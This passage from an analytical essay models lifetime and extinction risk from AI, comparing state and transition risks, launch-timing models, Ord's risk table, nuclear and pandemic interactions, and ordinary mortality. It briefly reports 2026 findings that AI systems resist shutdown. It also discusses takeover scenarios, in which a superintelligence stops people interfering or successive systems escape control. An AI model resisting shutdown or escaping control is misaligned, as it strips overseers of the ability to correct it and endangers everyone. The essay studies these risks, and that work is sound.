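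Critics reply that the study concentrates on the wrong step, because an AI system could take control without killing everyone. Germany did not have to kill all nine million Dutch people in 1940; the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once in control, the critics argue, AI could take centuries to kill everyone else, or leave people alive without any power. The reply is persuasive about disempowerment, which the study does not try to assess. It is weaker on extinction within a lifetime, since an AI system that took centuries would not kill many of the people alive today. The study also considers only three methods, and a system more capable than its investigators might find another.

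### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Vermeer doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for that view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligent AI to support such an estimate. No one has a theory of AI development that would allow a calculation like the one for asteroids, either. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for governments to treat them as more than feelings expressed as numbers.

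Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can tell which forecasters are good at estimating AI risk. Waiting would not help much: an observer who starts out trusting yearly estimates of 1% and 0.1% equally should be only 52% confident in the lower one after ten years without a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They argue that when a democratic government restricts what people may do, it owes them a justification that doesn't rest on such contested beliefs.

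Much of this is right, and the 2022 tournament supports it, since forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not show whose long-range views to trust. But governments still have to decide how to respond to the risk, even without an estimate. A government that ignores extinction from AI is acting as if the risk were small or impossible to reduce, and it has no better evidence for that than the forecasters have for their numbers.

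The forecasts may also be more useful for comparisons than for absolute levels. An expert who is too gloomy about AI in general will overstate the risk under both slow and rapid progress, and some of that error will cancel in the ratio. The panel's finding that rapid progress multiplies the risk about fivefold could therefore be roughly right even if the 2% and 10% estimates are both far off. It could also be wrong if the experts share a mistaken idea of why speed is dangerous.

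Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues for acting without a settled estimate. He is a mathematician who does not know how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because so much was at stake. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But nobody can check that 0.1 figure either, and the institute's real effect might be a thousandth of that, or nothing.

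One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought the dispute over numbers hardly mattered, because people should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. This argument is reasonable for precautions with few drawbacks, which would be worth taking at either probability. It is weaker for measures such as halting AI development, where the benefits people would give up could outweigh a 1% risk but not a 25% one.

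## Is the danger from AI a one-time passage or a permanent yearly risk?

Evan Hubinger's estimate, a more than 10% chance of extinction from AI, covers only the next decade. What it means for a whole lifetime depends on what happens after that. If the danger continued at 10% a decade, it would add up to 57% over 80 years. But perhaps AI is dangerous mainly while people are first learning to build systems more capable than themselves. If they get through that decade and the risk then drops to 0.01% a year, the 80-year total is only about 11%:

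1 − 0.9 × 0.9999^70 ≈ 10.6%

A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to 9.6% over the first decade and 55% over 80 years. Two people could therefore agree almost exactly about the next ten years and still differ fivefold about the lifetime risk of a child born today, if one expects the danger to end after that decade and the other expects it to continue.

The steady hazard is a state risk, and the dangerous decade is a transition risk. Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the one-time danger a "step risk". *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a state risk grows with the time people are exposed to it, which is a reason to end the exposure soon. A transition risk begins only when the transition does, and its total size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there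 is no general reason to hurry or delay the transition.

The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. It also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made. That inference is shaky, since nuclear war is a human-made state risk. A transition risk can also turn into a state risk, as happened with nuclear weapons. Physicists built the first atomic bomb in only a few years, but the arsenals that followed have carried some risk of war every year since.

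If AI leaves a similar hazard behind, even a small one could matter. The table assumes a 10% risk in the first decade, then a constant rate of risk for 70 years.

| Yearly hazard after the first decade | Total risk over 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 55% |

At about 0.15% a year, the 70 years after the transition would be as dangerous as the transition itself.

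### The time of perils

Many people who think the present is very dangerous also think the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations on many planets discover science, quickly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to limit its use or perish. He called this stage the "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view, and Toby Ord calls the same period "the precipice". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord compared it to a narrow ledge that humanity must walk along, and said it began when the atomic bomb raised human-made risk above natural risk. He believes humanity will never face a more dangerous period.

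Ord spoke of surviving "the next few centuries", a short time for a species but several human lifetimes. If his estimated risk of 1 in 6 a century stays constant until 2300 and then vanishes, someone born today still faces about a 14% risk over 80 years, the same as if it never fell. The time of perils would have to end within decades to lower the lifetime risk of anyone alive today by much.

David Thorstad doubts that the danger will end. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century of value, however high the risk is, because the people saved face the same danger in the next century.

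A time of perils changes this result, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1%, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perils last 50 centuries, it is worth about 0.1 centuries at either level of later risk. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they should put a lot of effort into surviving, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do.

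Thorstad's standard is much stricter than the one for a single lifetime. A hazard of 0.01% a year is about 1% a century, which he would consider too high to secure a very long future, but it would add less than one percentage point to a person's risk over 70 years. Someone can therefore accept his argument about the far future and still expect the risk to drop a lot within their own lifetime.

His demand for an explanation applies over any period, though. People who think that risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so they need to explain why the risk would fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. One example he considers is greater international unity. India and China each contain more than 15% of the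 world's population, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either of them and have less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk. Even compared with a country containing 5% of humanity, the factor would be only twenty, far smaller than the factor by which he thinks the risk must fall.

Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes combined at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus could probably reach Mars too.

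### Can wealth buy safety?

Thorstad considers the economic argument to be among the best for a time of perils. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work this out in a model where the yearly hazard is:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

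Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that froze its consumption and devoted all further growth to safety could lower the hazard.

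At first, a planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, the planner starts to give some up, and the hazard falls. How fast it falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks exponentially and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, but if γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates in economics, and get about a 65% chance that humanity never destroys itself.

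This is good news for the species but does little for people alive now. With these settings, the hazard climbs from about 0.11% a year today to 0.18% in 25 years, then takes more than a century to halve. The total risk over the next 80 years is about 11%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assumed the starting level, choosing it to match Stern's 0.1% a year, the same modelling assumption that the 2016 car-crash comparison presented as an estimate.

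In the model, if the hazard depends only on the level of technology and society is on its way to safety, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Jumping ahead ten years would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress forever would leave a permanent hazard, so humanity would have no chance of surviving indefinitely.

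But this result is about state risk. Suppose instead that the danger comes from developing new technology, which is transition risk, and that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time needed to reach a given level, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, and if ζ is below 1, going faster is safer. These figures leave out any response from policymakers, who might take more precautions when progress is fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of transition risk, so their argument for speed is weakest for the technology that most people want to apply it to.

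In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They compare faster and slower growth in technology as a whole, which is a different question from whether to slow one dangerous branch. They also accept, in a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, because nobody would then carry out the most advanced experiments.

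The assumption that society chooses its safety spending well is harder to accept. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. In a forum discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. During the Cold War, for example, the United States built thousands of warheads while it was the richest country in the world. Another commenter raised the argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, in which case slower growth would give safety researchers more time. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2020 that eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

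Thorstad also objected that existential risk in the 2020 model comes from consumption, when most people who worry about it blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets this criticism, and technology can raise the hazard directly in that model. The worry about rivalry remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

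### What an aligned AI would and would not fix

Growing wealth reduces risk too slowly to make most people alive today much safer. An AI that reliably did what people intended might reduce it faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that such an AI could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. AI is the one explanation for a sudden drop in risk that Thorstad deliberately leaves aside, because it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. In the version he mentions, a single entity uses AI to control civilisation and manage its risks.

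A single controller might well stop terrorists from releasing a virus. But if it were cruel or mistaken, nobody could remove it, and Ord counts permanent totalitarian rule as an existential catastrophe. The less drastic alternative is for many governments and companies to have aligned AI, but several dangers would remain.

The most obvious lasting danger is misuse, because a more obedient system could also be a better weapon. The danger grows with the number of users. Suppose that each organisation with a sufficiently powerful system has a 0.01% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Ten such organisations would create a hazard of about 0.1% a year, or 7.7% over 80 years. With a hundred, it would be about 1% a year, or 55% over 80 years. Better defences could keep the hazard down as AI spreads, if people build them and keep them ahead of the attackers.

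Control could also fail later. The first superintelligent system might be safe, but its successors, trained by different people with different methods, might not be. If developers released one new generation a year and each had a 0.5% chance of escaping control for good, the total risk over 80 years would be 33%. Each release would be a transition risk, but together they would add up like a state risk. The total would be lower if the generations shared most of their risks, because a long run of safe releases would then be evidence that the method worked.

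Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the middle position that aligned superintelligence could solve some, but not all, of the problems that come after it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the remaining risk would be closer to 0.01% or 1% a year, a difference that would greatly change the lifetime total.

The expert panel's 2026 forecasts hint at a lasting hazard more than a single dangerous decade. Assuming rapid progress, the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe implied by the experts' medians falls by only about half after 2050. Experts who expect a one-time transition but don't know when it will come would also spread its risk over many years, but that explanation is less likely here because in the rapid scenario AI already matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. These are also group medians, and individual experts may expect the risk to change over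 time in quite different ways.

### How long to wait

If AI would end other dangers but is itself risky to launch, there is a best time to launch it. Bostrom attributes a minimal model of this choice to Binder (2021). Let h be the yearly background risk of extinction without superintelligence, and let x(t) be the chance that launching it after t years causes extinction. A successful launch ends all further risk. The chance that humanity comes through is the chance of lasting until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

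P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − x(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research makes progress, raises the second. To find the best moment, take the derivative with respect to t:

P′(t) = e^(−ht) × [−x′(t) − h(1 − x(t))]

Here −x′(t) is how much the launch risk falls per year. Waiting is better than launching as long as that fall is larger than h(1 − x), the background hazard times the chance that a launch now would succeed. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

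Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year, so that x(t) = 0.1 × e^(−0.1t). The yearly fall is then 0.1x, and the best time comes when 0.1x = h(1 − x), or:

x = h / (h + 0.1)

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, this gives a launch risk of 0.99%, which takes about 23 years of safety research to reach. Waiting that long cuts the total chance of extinction from 10%, the risk of launching immediately, to 3.3%. More than two-thirds of that 3.3% is background risk from the years of waiting.

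| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 46 years | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 7 years | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 1 year | 9.1% | 10% |
| 2% | None | 10% | 10% |

The answer depends heavily on h, which nobody knows well. If h includes only natural dangers, humanity's 200,000-year record limits it to 1 in 87,000 a year, and at that limit the best wait is about 68 years. Bostrom leaned towards patience in his 2014 book for this reason. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. By 2026 he thought the background risk would probably rise as other powerful technologies emerged.

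Launching somewhat before or after the best date adds little risk. With a 0.1% background hazard, waiting 15 or 35 years instead of 23 raises the total risk only from 3.3% to 3.7%. The rate of safety progress matters more. If the launch risk shrank by 2% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would be 37 years and the total risk would still be 8.2%.

The model treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but in reality particular companies and governments would decide when to launch. A government that cared only about its own survival and saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed by a rival would want to launch after about a year, even if waiting 23 years would be best for humanity. The model also assumes that the launch risk falls simply because time passes, but in practice it falls only if people use the time to make AI safer.

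The model's most important simplification is that a successful launch ends all danger. If a successful launch instead leaves a lasting hazard of m a year, it lowers the background hazard h by only h − m, which replaces h in the rule for when to launch. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a remaining hazard of 0.05%, the best wait grows from 23 years to 30. If the remaining hazard is as large as the background one, launching superintelligence cannot improve humanity's chance of survival, however safe the launch itself becomes.

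## Does AI raise lifetime risk above that of earlier decades?

AI affects a person's lifetime risk partly by creating a new danger, loss of control over AI systems, and partly by changing dangers that existed before it. It might help someone design a virus or push two nuclear powers towards war, and it might also help prevent both. The difference it makes is:

added risk = AI's own risk + increase in other risks − reduction in other risks

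Many published estimates cover only the risk from AI, or are unclear about what they cover. To tell whether life has become more dangerous than in earlier decades, we also need an estimate of the risk people faced then.

### Ord's table of existential risks

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the best-known attempt to put all these dangers on one list. Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each one causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

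| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
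| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord put the risk over the whole twentieth century at only about 1 in 100, so on his figures the danger has grown about seventeenfold. AI is the largest single reason, but it isn't the only one. Without AI, the other rows still combine to about 8.7%, nearly nine times his figure for the twentieth century. Adding AI roughly doubles that. (With AI, the rows combine to nearly 18%, slightly more than 1 in 6, because Ord rounded them.)

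In the podcast episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained how he reached the AI figure. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

He also said that the total of 1 in 6 allows for people recognizing the danger and acting on it. If the world continued to mostly ignore these risks, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. He dates a catastrophe to when it can no longer be prevented, which for climate change could be centuries before the deaths. Some of the 1 in 6 therefore comes from catastrophes that would kill nobody now alive.

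Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a reader's response to the book, argues that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. It also questions his estimates for "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which include nanotechnology and permanent dystopia. Ord rated each of these two categories at least twenty times as dangerous as nuclear war. He defended the "unforeseen" estimate by arguing that people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict today's main dangers. That is a fair reason to put the figure well above zero, but it doesn't favour his 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

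Any list like this also tends to exaggerate the danger it ranks highest. Suppose ten dangers each carry a true risk of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one will be estimated at 1% and top the list. AI could be at the top of Ord's table partly for this reason. The bias would be small if the true risks differed by much more than the typical error, but nobody knows whether they do.

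Ord reviewed the main risks in February 2024 but gave no new numbers, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were well below the worst path and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

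On AI, he worried about the race between large companies but welcomed the new attention from governments. He also found some comfort in language models. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values, whereas language models had been trained on a vast amount of writing about them and did not have to be agents. The last point is less comforting now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI coding agents as already crucial to building AI.

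### Counting the same virus twice

It is unclear what Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" includes. He wrote mostly about an AI system seizing control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that the figure might or might not cover an obedient system with a malicious owner, or one that makes nuclear war more likely as a side effect. If it covers misuse, a virus that terrorists design with an AI model belongs in two rows of the table.

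An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic over 80 years is 2% without AI and 3% with it. Cases in which the attackers use AI account for two of those three percentage points. AI adds one of these two points, and the other covers pandemics that the attackers would have caused anyway by a slower route. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from loss of control over AI.

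A specialist in pandemics would report a risk of 3%. A specialist in AI, counting every catastrophe that involved AI, would report 5% + 2% = 7%. Adding the two gives 10%, but the true total is 8%, because both specialists count the 2% risk from AI-assisted pandemics. The AI specialist's 7% also overstates AI's effect. Without AI the total would be 2%, so AI adds 6 points.

Deleting AI-assisted pandemics from the AI specialist's list would fix the double counting, but the list would then show 5% and miss the extra percentage point of pandemic risk that AI causes. The only safe method is to estimate the total risk with AI and without it, then subtract the second estimate from the first.

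### How AI changes older dangers

In his 2024 review, Ord described how language models could add to the danger from engineered pandemics by enabling more people to cause one. If one in a million capable people would try, the chance that at least one tries is 1% with 10,000 capable people and 63% with a million.

This group is also growing for reasons other than AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute interview that predates ChatGPT, Ord said that university students had reproduced two major breakthroughs in genetic engineering within two years. Some of the growth would have happened without AI and belongs in the baseline.

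The number of people able to defend against a pandemic grows too. Vaccines usually took many years to develop before COVID-19, when researchers produced several within a year. Whether better technology helps attackers or defenders more may depend on whether the attack is meant to kill millions or to cause extinction. An attacker could kill millions by getting past the defences of some countries, but would have to get past the defences of every country to cause extinction, because humanity would survive if even one country kept the disease out.

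AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, too. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared the risk of global catastrophe from two military uses of AI, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one soon, since existing weapons of mass destruction are cheaper for the purpose. They were more worried about AI in or around the systems that control nuclear weapons.

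Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could go wrong. Faster warfare would leave leaders less time to think, which might tempt a government to let AI decide when to launch. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want a similar one. AI is also harder to count than missiles. Two governments might both go to war expecting to win, because they disagreed about which was stronger or because one entered the crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

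In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also worry that AI could expose an enemy's submarines to a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep submarines hidden even from a superintelligence. He may be right about the technology, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the mere fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire.

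AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms-control agreements, allow countries to make promises they can't easily break, and correct the misperceptions that lead to wars. Economic growth from AI might leave countries with less to fight over.

Nobody has measured AI's net effect on lifetime risk. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review that covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear command, notes a lack of both probability estimates and early-warning indicators. Even a modest effect would matter. If nuclear war had a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would kill 30% of humanity, the chance of war over 80 years would be 33%, and one person's chance of dying in it would be about 10%. That person's risk would rise to 13.6% if AI raised the yearly chance of war to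 0.75%, and fall to 5.4% if AI halved it to 0.25%. Either change would be larger than the 3% chance of extinction from AI that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

### Two lifetimes

The same nuclear figures allow a rough comparison of the 80-year risk for a person born in 1945 and one born in 2025. All the inputs are illustrative. For the person born in 1945, the calculation includes only nuclear war and assumes that 1 nuclear war in 100 would end humanity. This is in line with Ord's remark to the Future of Life Institute that it is hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity would survive one.

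There are three cases for the person born in 2025. In the low case, AI is nearly harmless and makes nuclear war slightly less likely, and better defences cancel out any help it gives to people who want to cause a pandemic. In the middle case, AI poses a substantial risk of its own but does not change the risk of nuclear war. In the high case, it makes all of these risks worse.

| | AI's own extinction risk | Yearly nuclear hazard | Extra pandemic risk from AI | One person's risk of death | Risk of extinction |
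|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1945 | None | 0.5% | None | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Born 2025, low | 0.3% | 0.4% | None | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Born 2025, middle | 5% | 0.5% | 5% chance, kills a tenth | 15% | 5% |
| Born 2025, high | 20% | 0.75% | 10% chance, kills a fifth | 32% | 20% |

In the middle case, the person born in 2025 is about one and a half times as likely to die in a catastrophe as the person born in 1945. In the high case, they are more than three times as likely. In the low case, AI makes the individual safer, because nuclear war is less likely, but it nearly doubles the risk of extinction.

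The ranking of the two dangers can also depend on whether we compare the risk of one person dying or the risk of human extinction. In the middle case, a person has a 9.9% chance of dying from nuclear war and a 5% chance of dying from loss of control over AI, but AI is about fifteen times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. With these nuclear inputs, nuclear war is the greater personal danger and AI the greater extinction danger whenever AI's own risk is between 0.33% and 9.9%. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, both fall in that range. At 20%, the figure from the worried group in the follow-up study, AI is the greater danger on both measures.

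The comparison is just as sensitive to the nuclear inputs. The 2024 survey of nuclear experts implies a rate of about 0.24% a year, which gives the person born in 1945 about a 5% chance of dying in a nuclear war. A 5% risk from AI would roughly double that. Martin Hellman's rate of 1% a year gives a chance of about 17%, so the same risk from AI would be a much smaller relative increase. Two people who agree about the risk from AI could therefore disagree about whether it makes life much more dangerous than it was during the Cold War.

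The decades without a nuclear war are a reason to favour the lower nuclear rates, and so to think AI makes a bigger difference.

The table ignores deaths from other causes, so it probably slightly understates AI's importance. People born in 2025 may face most of the danger from AI while they are young, whereas a steady nuclear hazard continues into years that many of them won't live to see.

### Evidence from 2026

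Evidence published in 2026 makes the low case harder to defend, at least where AI assists attackers. It includes the findings described earlier on help with biological weapons, resistance to shutdown and malicious AI agents. Rendall and colleagues also cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced systems. Such manipulation would be dangerous if a government relied on one of these systems during a nuclear crisis.

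Turning findings like these into a probability of extinction is much harder. Suppose extinction would require an AI system capable of causing it, a tendency to use that capability, the failure of every safeguard, and no surviving groups of people. If each of these has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.01%. If new tests then raised the chance of sufficient capability from 10% to 90%, the total would become 0.09%. But if the other three conditions each had a 50% chance, the same tests would raise the total from 1.25% to about 11%. The tests multiply the risk by nine in both examples, but they don't show which example is closer to the truth.

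Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help estimate its lifetime risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from small events to very large ones, as researchers do with terrorism deaths. There are too few AI deaths to establish a trend, and any estimate would probably give a very low chance of extinction. The estimate would also describe current AI, whereas the worry is about what people will build later.

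The evidence is more informative about catastrophes smaller than extinction. If an AI model helps a novice produce a known pathogen, many people could die even if the model has no harmful tendencies and the pathogen doesn't reach every isolated population. Measurements of how much a model helps are therefore directly relevant to the pandemic column of the table, but much less relevant to the extinction column.

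### Normal technology, near-certain doom or a way out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the high case, and would probably object to filling in the table at all, since they regard AI existential risk probabilities as too unreliable to guide policy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that a new capability has little effect until organisations work out how to use it, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They therefore expect people to have time to notice and fix problems, and think the best protection is a society that can withstand many kinds of shock.

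Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, agrees about most uses of AI and notes that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier technological revolution. But he thinks AI also carries a small chance of irreversible disaster, as nuclear weapons do. One of his tests for whether AI has stopped behaving like a normal technology is whether AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight. Rendall and colleagues think AI is arguably already starting to speed up its own development, but this does not meet Makrehchi's test as long as people supervise the work.

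Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts quickly. It offers less protection against attackers, who don't need anyone's approval to use a new tool. Governments can also move fast when they feel threatened. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the first reactor.

At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers train AI systems without being able to choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would have reason to stop people from interfering, and humanity would get no second attempt. If "everyone dies" means a 95% chance of extinction once superintelligence is built, and Ord was right that there is a 50% chance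 of superintelligence this century, the risk over the century is about 48%, far above the high case. Nearly all of that risk depends on whether anyone builds such a system, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the attempt.

Their point about second attempts is strong, because a safeguard that works on a weaker system may fail on one able to defeat it. But it supports a high risk more easily than a near-certain one. An estimate of 95% requires confidence that every safeguard people might invent before then will fail too. Ord observes that language models have learned a great deal about human values, but this doesn't settle the question because, as he says, the difficulty now is making AI systems care about those values.

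*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, finds five speakers who expect advanced AI to remove existing threats such as nuclear war and engineered disease. They reason that these threats exist and that AI can remove them, and most of the doubt is about whether it can.

If they are right and AI cuts the annual risk of nuclear war by nine-tenths, from 0.5% to 0.05%, one person's chance of dying in a nuclear war over 80 years falls from 9.9% to 1.2%. AI would then make that person safer overall as long as its own risk of killing them was below about 9%. The trade-off is far worse for extinction. Nuclear war accounted for only 0.33% of extinction risk to begin with, so if AI's own extinction risk were 1%, humanity would be less likely to survive even if AI eliminated nuclear war.

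A defender of the bargain could reply that the comparison should include outcomes other than extinction. The survivors of a nuclear war might live under military dictatorships that kept fighting more nuclear wars, and civilisation might never recover. If one nuclear war in ten ended that way, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 3.3% over 80 years, and an AI risk of 2% could be worth accepting. But the AI would offer protection only once it existed and worked as intended. Until then, Rendall and colleagues warn, a race to build it could make nuclear war more likely.

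## How does AI risk compare with the risk of dying anyway?

Someone who survives the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI will still die of another cause, probably within a few decades. Some writers therefore compare the risk of dying from AI with the risk of ordinary death instead of with the risk of other catastrophes. The result depends heavily on a person's age.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, slightly less than Evan Hubinger's estimate. Spread evenly, that is 1.05% a year. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give the ordinary risks for Americans:

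| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Within ten years | Within ten years, with the AI risk added | Average years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 11% | 55.0 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 12% | 21% | 23.6 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 56% | 61% | 9.4 |

For a 25-year-old, AI would be eleven times as dangerous each year as everything else combined. For a 60-year-old it would be slightly more dangerous than everything else, and for an 80-year-old less than a quarter as dangerous. Young people also lose more from the same risk. A 10% chance of dying today takes 5.5 years off a 25-year-old's life expectancy, but less than one year off an 80-year-old's.

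The result for young people reverses if the AI risk estimate is much lower. The superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament works out to about 0.005% a year, which would increase a 25-year-old's ordinary risk of dying by only a twentieth.

### The argument about early death

In 2022 a 23-year-old British man, writing under a pseudonym on an online forum, argued that AI was his most likely cause of death in the next 30 years. He wanted to show that people can worry about AI without caring about distant generations. He combined Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that such AI would have a 7.9% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This gave him a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI by 2052. British mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else, so AI's share was:

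3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%

He estimated that no single ordinary cause accounted for more than a quarter of the 5.3%, or about 1.3%. AI would therefore still be the most likely single cause of death even if its true risk were half his estimate.

The 41% is a share of early deaths, and his chance of dying early because of AI was only 3.7%. The share is large mainly because few young people die. For a 25-year-old American, the same 3.7% would be about 35% of the risk of dying over 30 years, and for a 60-year-old, about 5%.

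Readers raised several objections. One was that Carlsmith's figure overstates the risk of death because it includes futures in which people lose power but stay alive. The author conceded that most people who make such forecasts already take AI risk seriously. Another reader objected to putting a speculative number beside a measured one. If the AI figure could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The author replied that uncertainty doesn't show which way an estimate is wrong, and that mortality tables also rest on the assumption that death rates will stay as they are. His reply is a good defence of making the comparison, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable.

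The most damaging objection was that he had left out other catastrophes. One reader assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a given Briton would die in it. Over 30 years, that gives a Briton a nearly 6% chance of dying in such a war, which is higher than the risk from AI and the risk from all ordinary causes. The author accepted the point and added a warning to his post, admitting that he had relied too much on estimates of existential risk.

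### Surgery or Russian roulette

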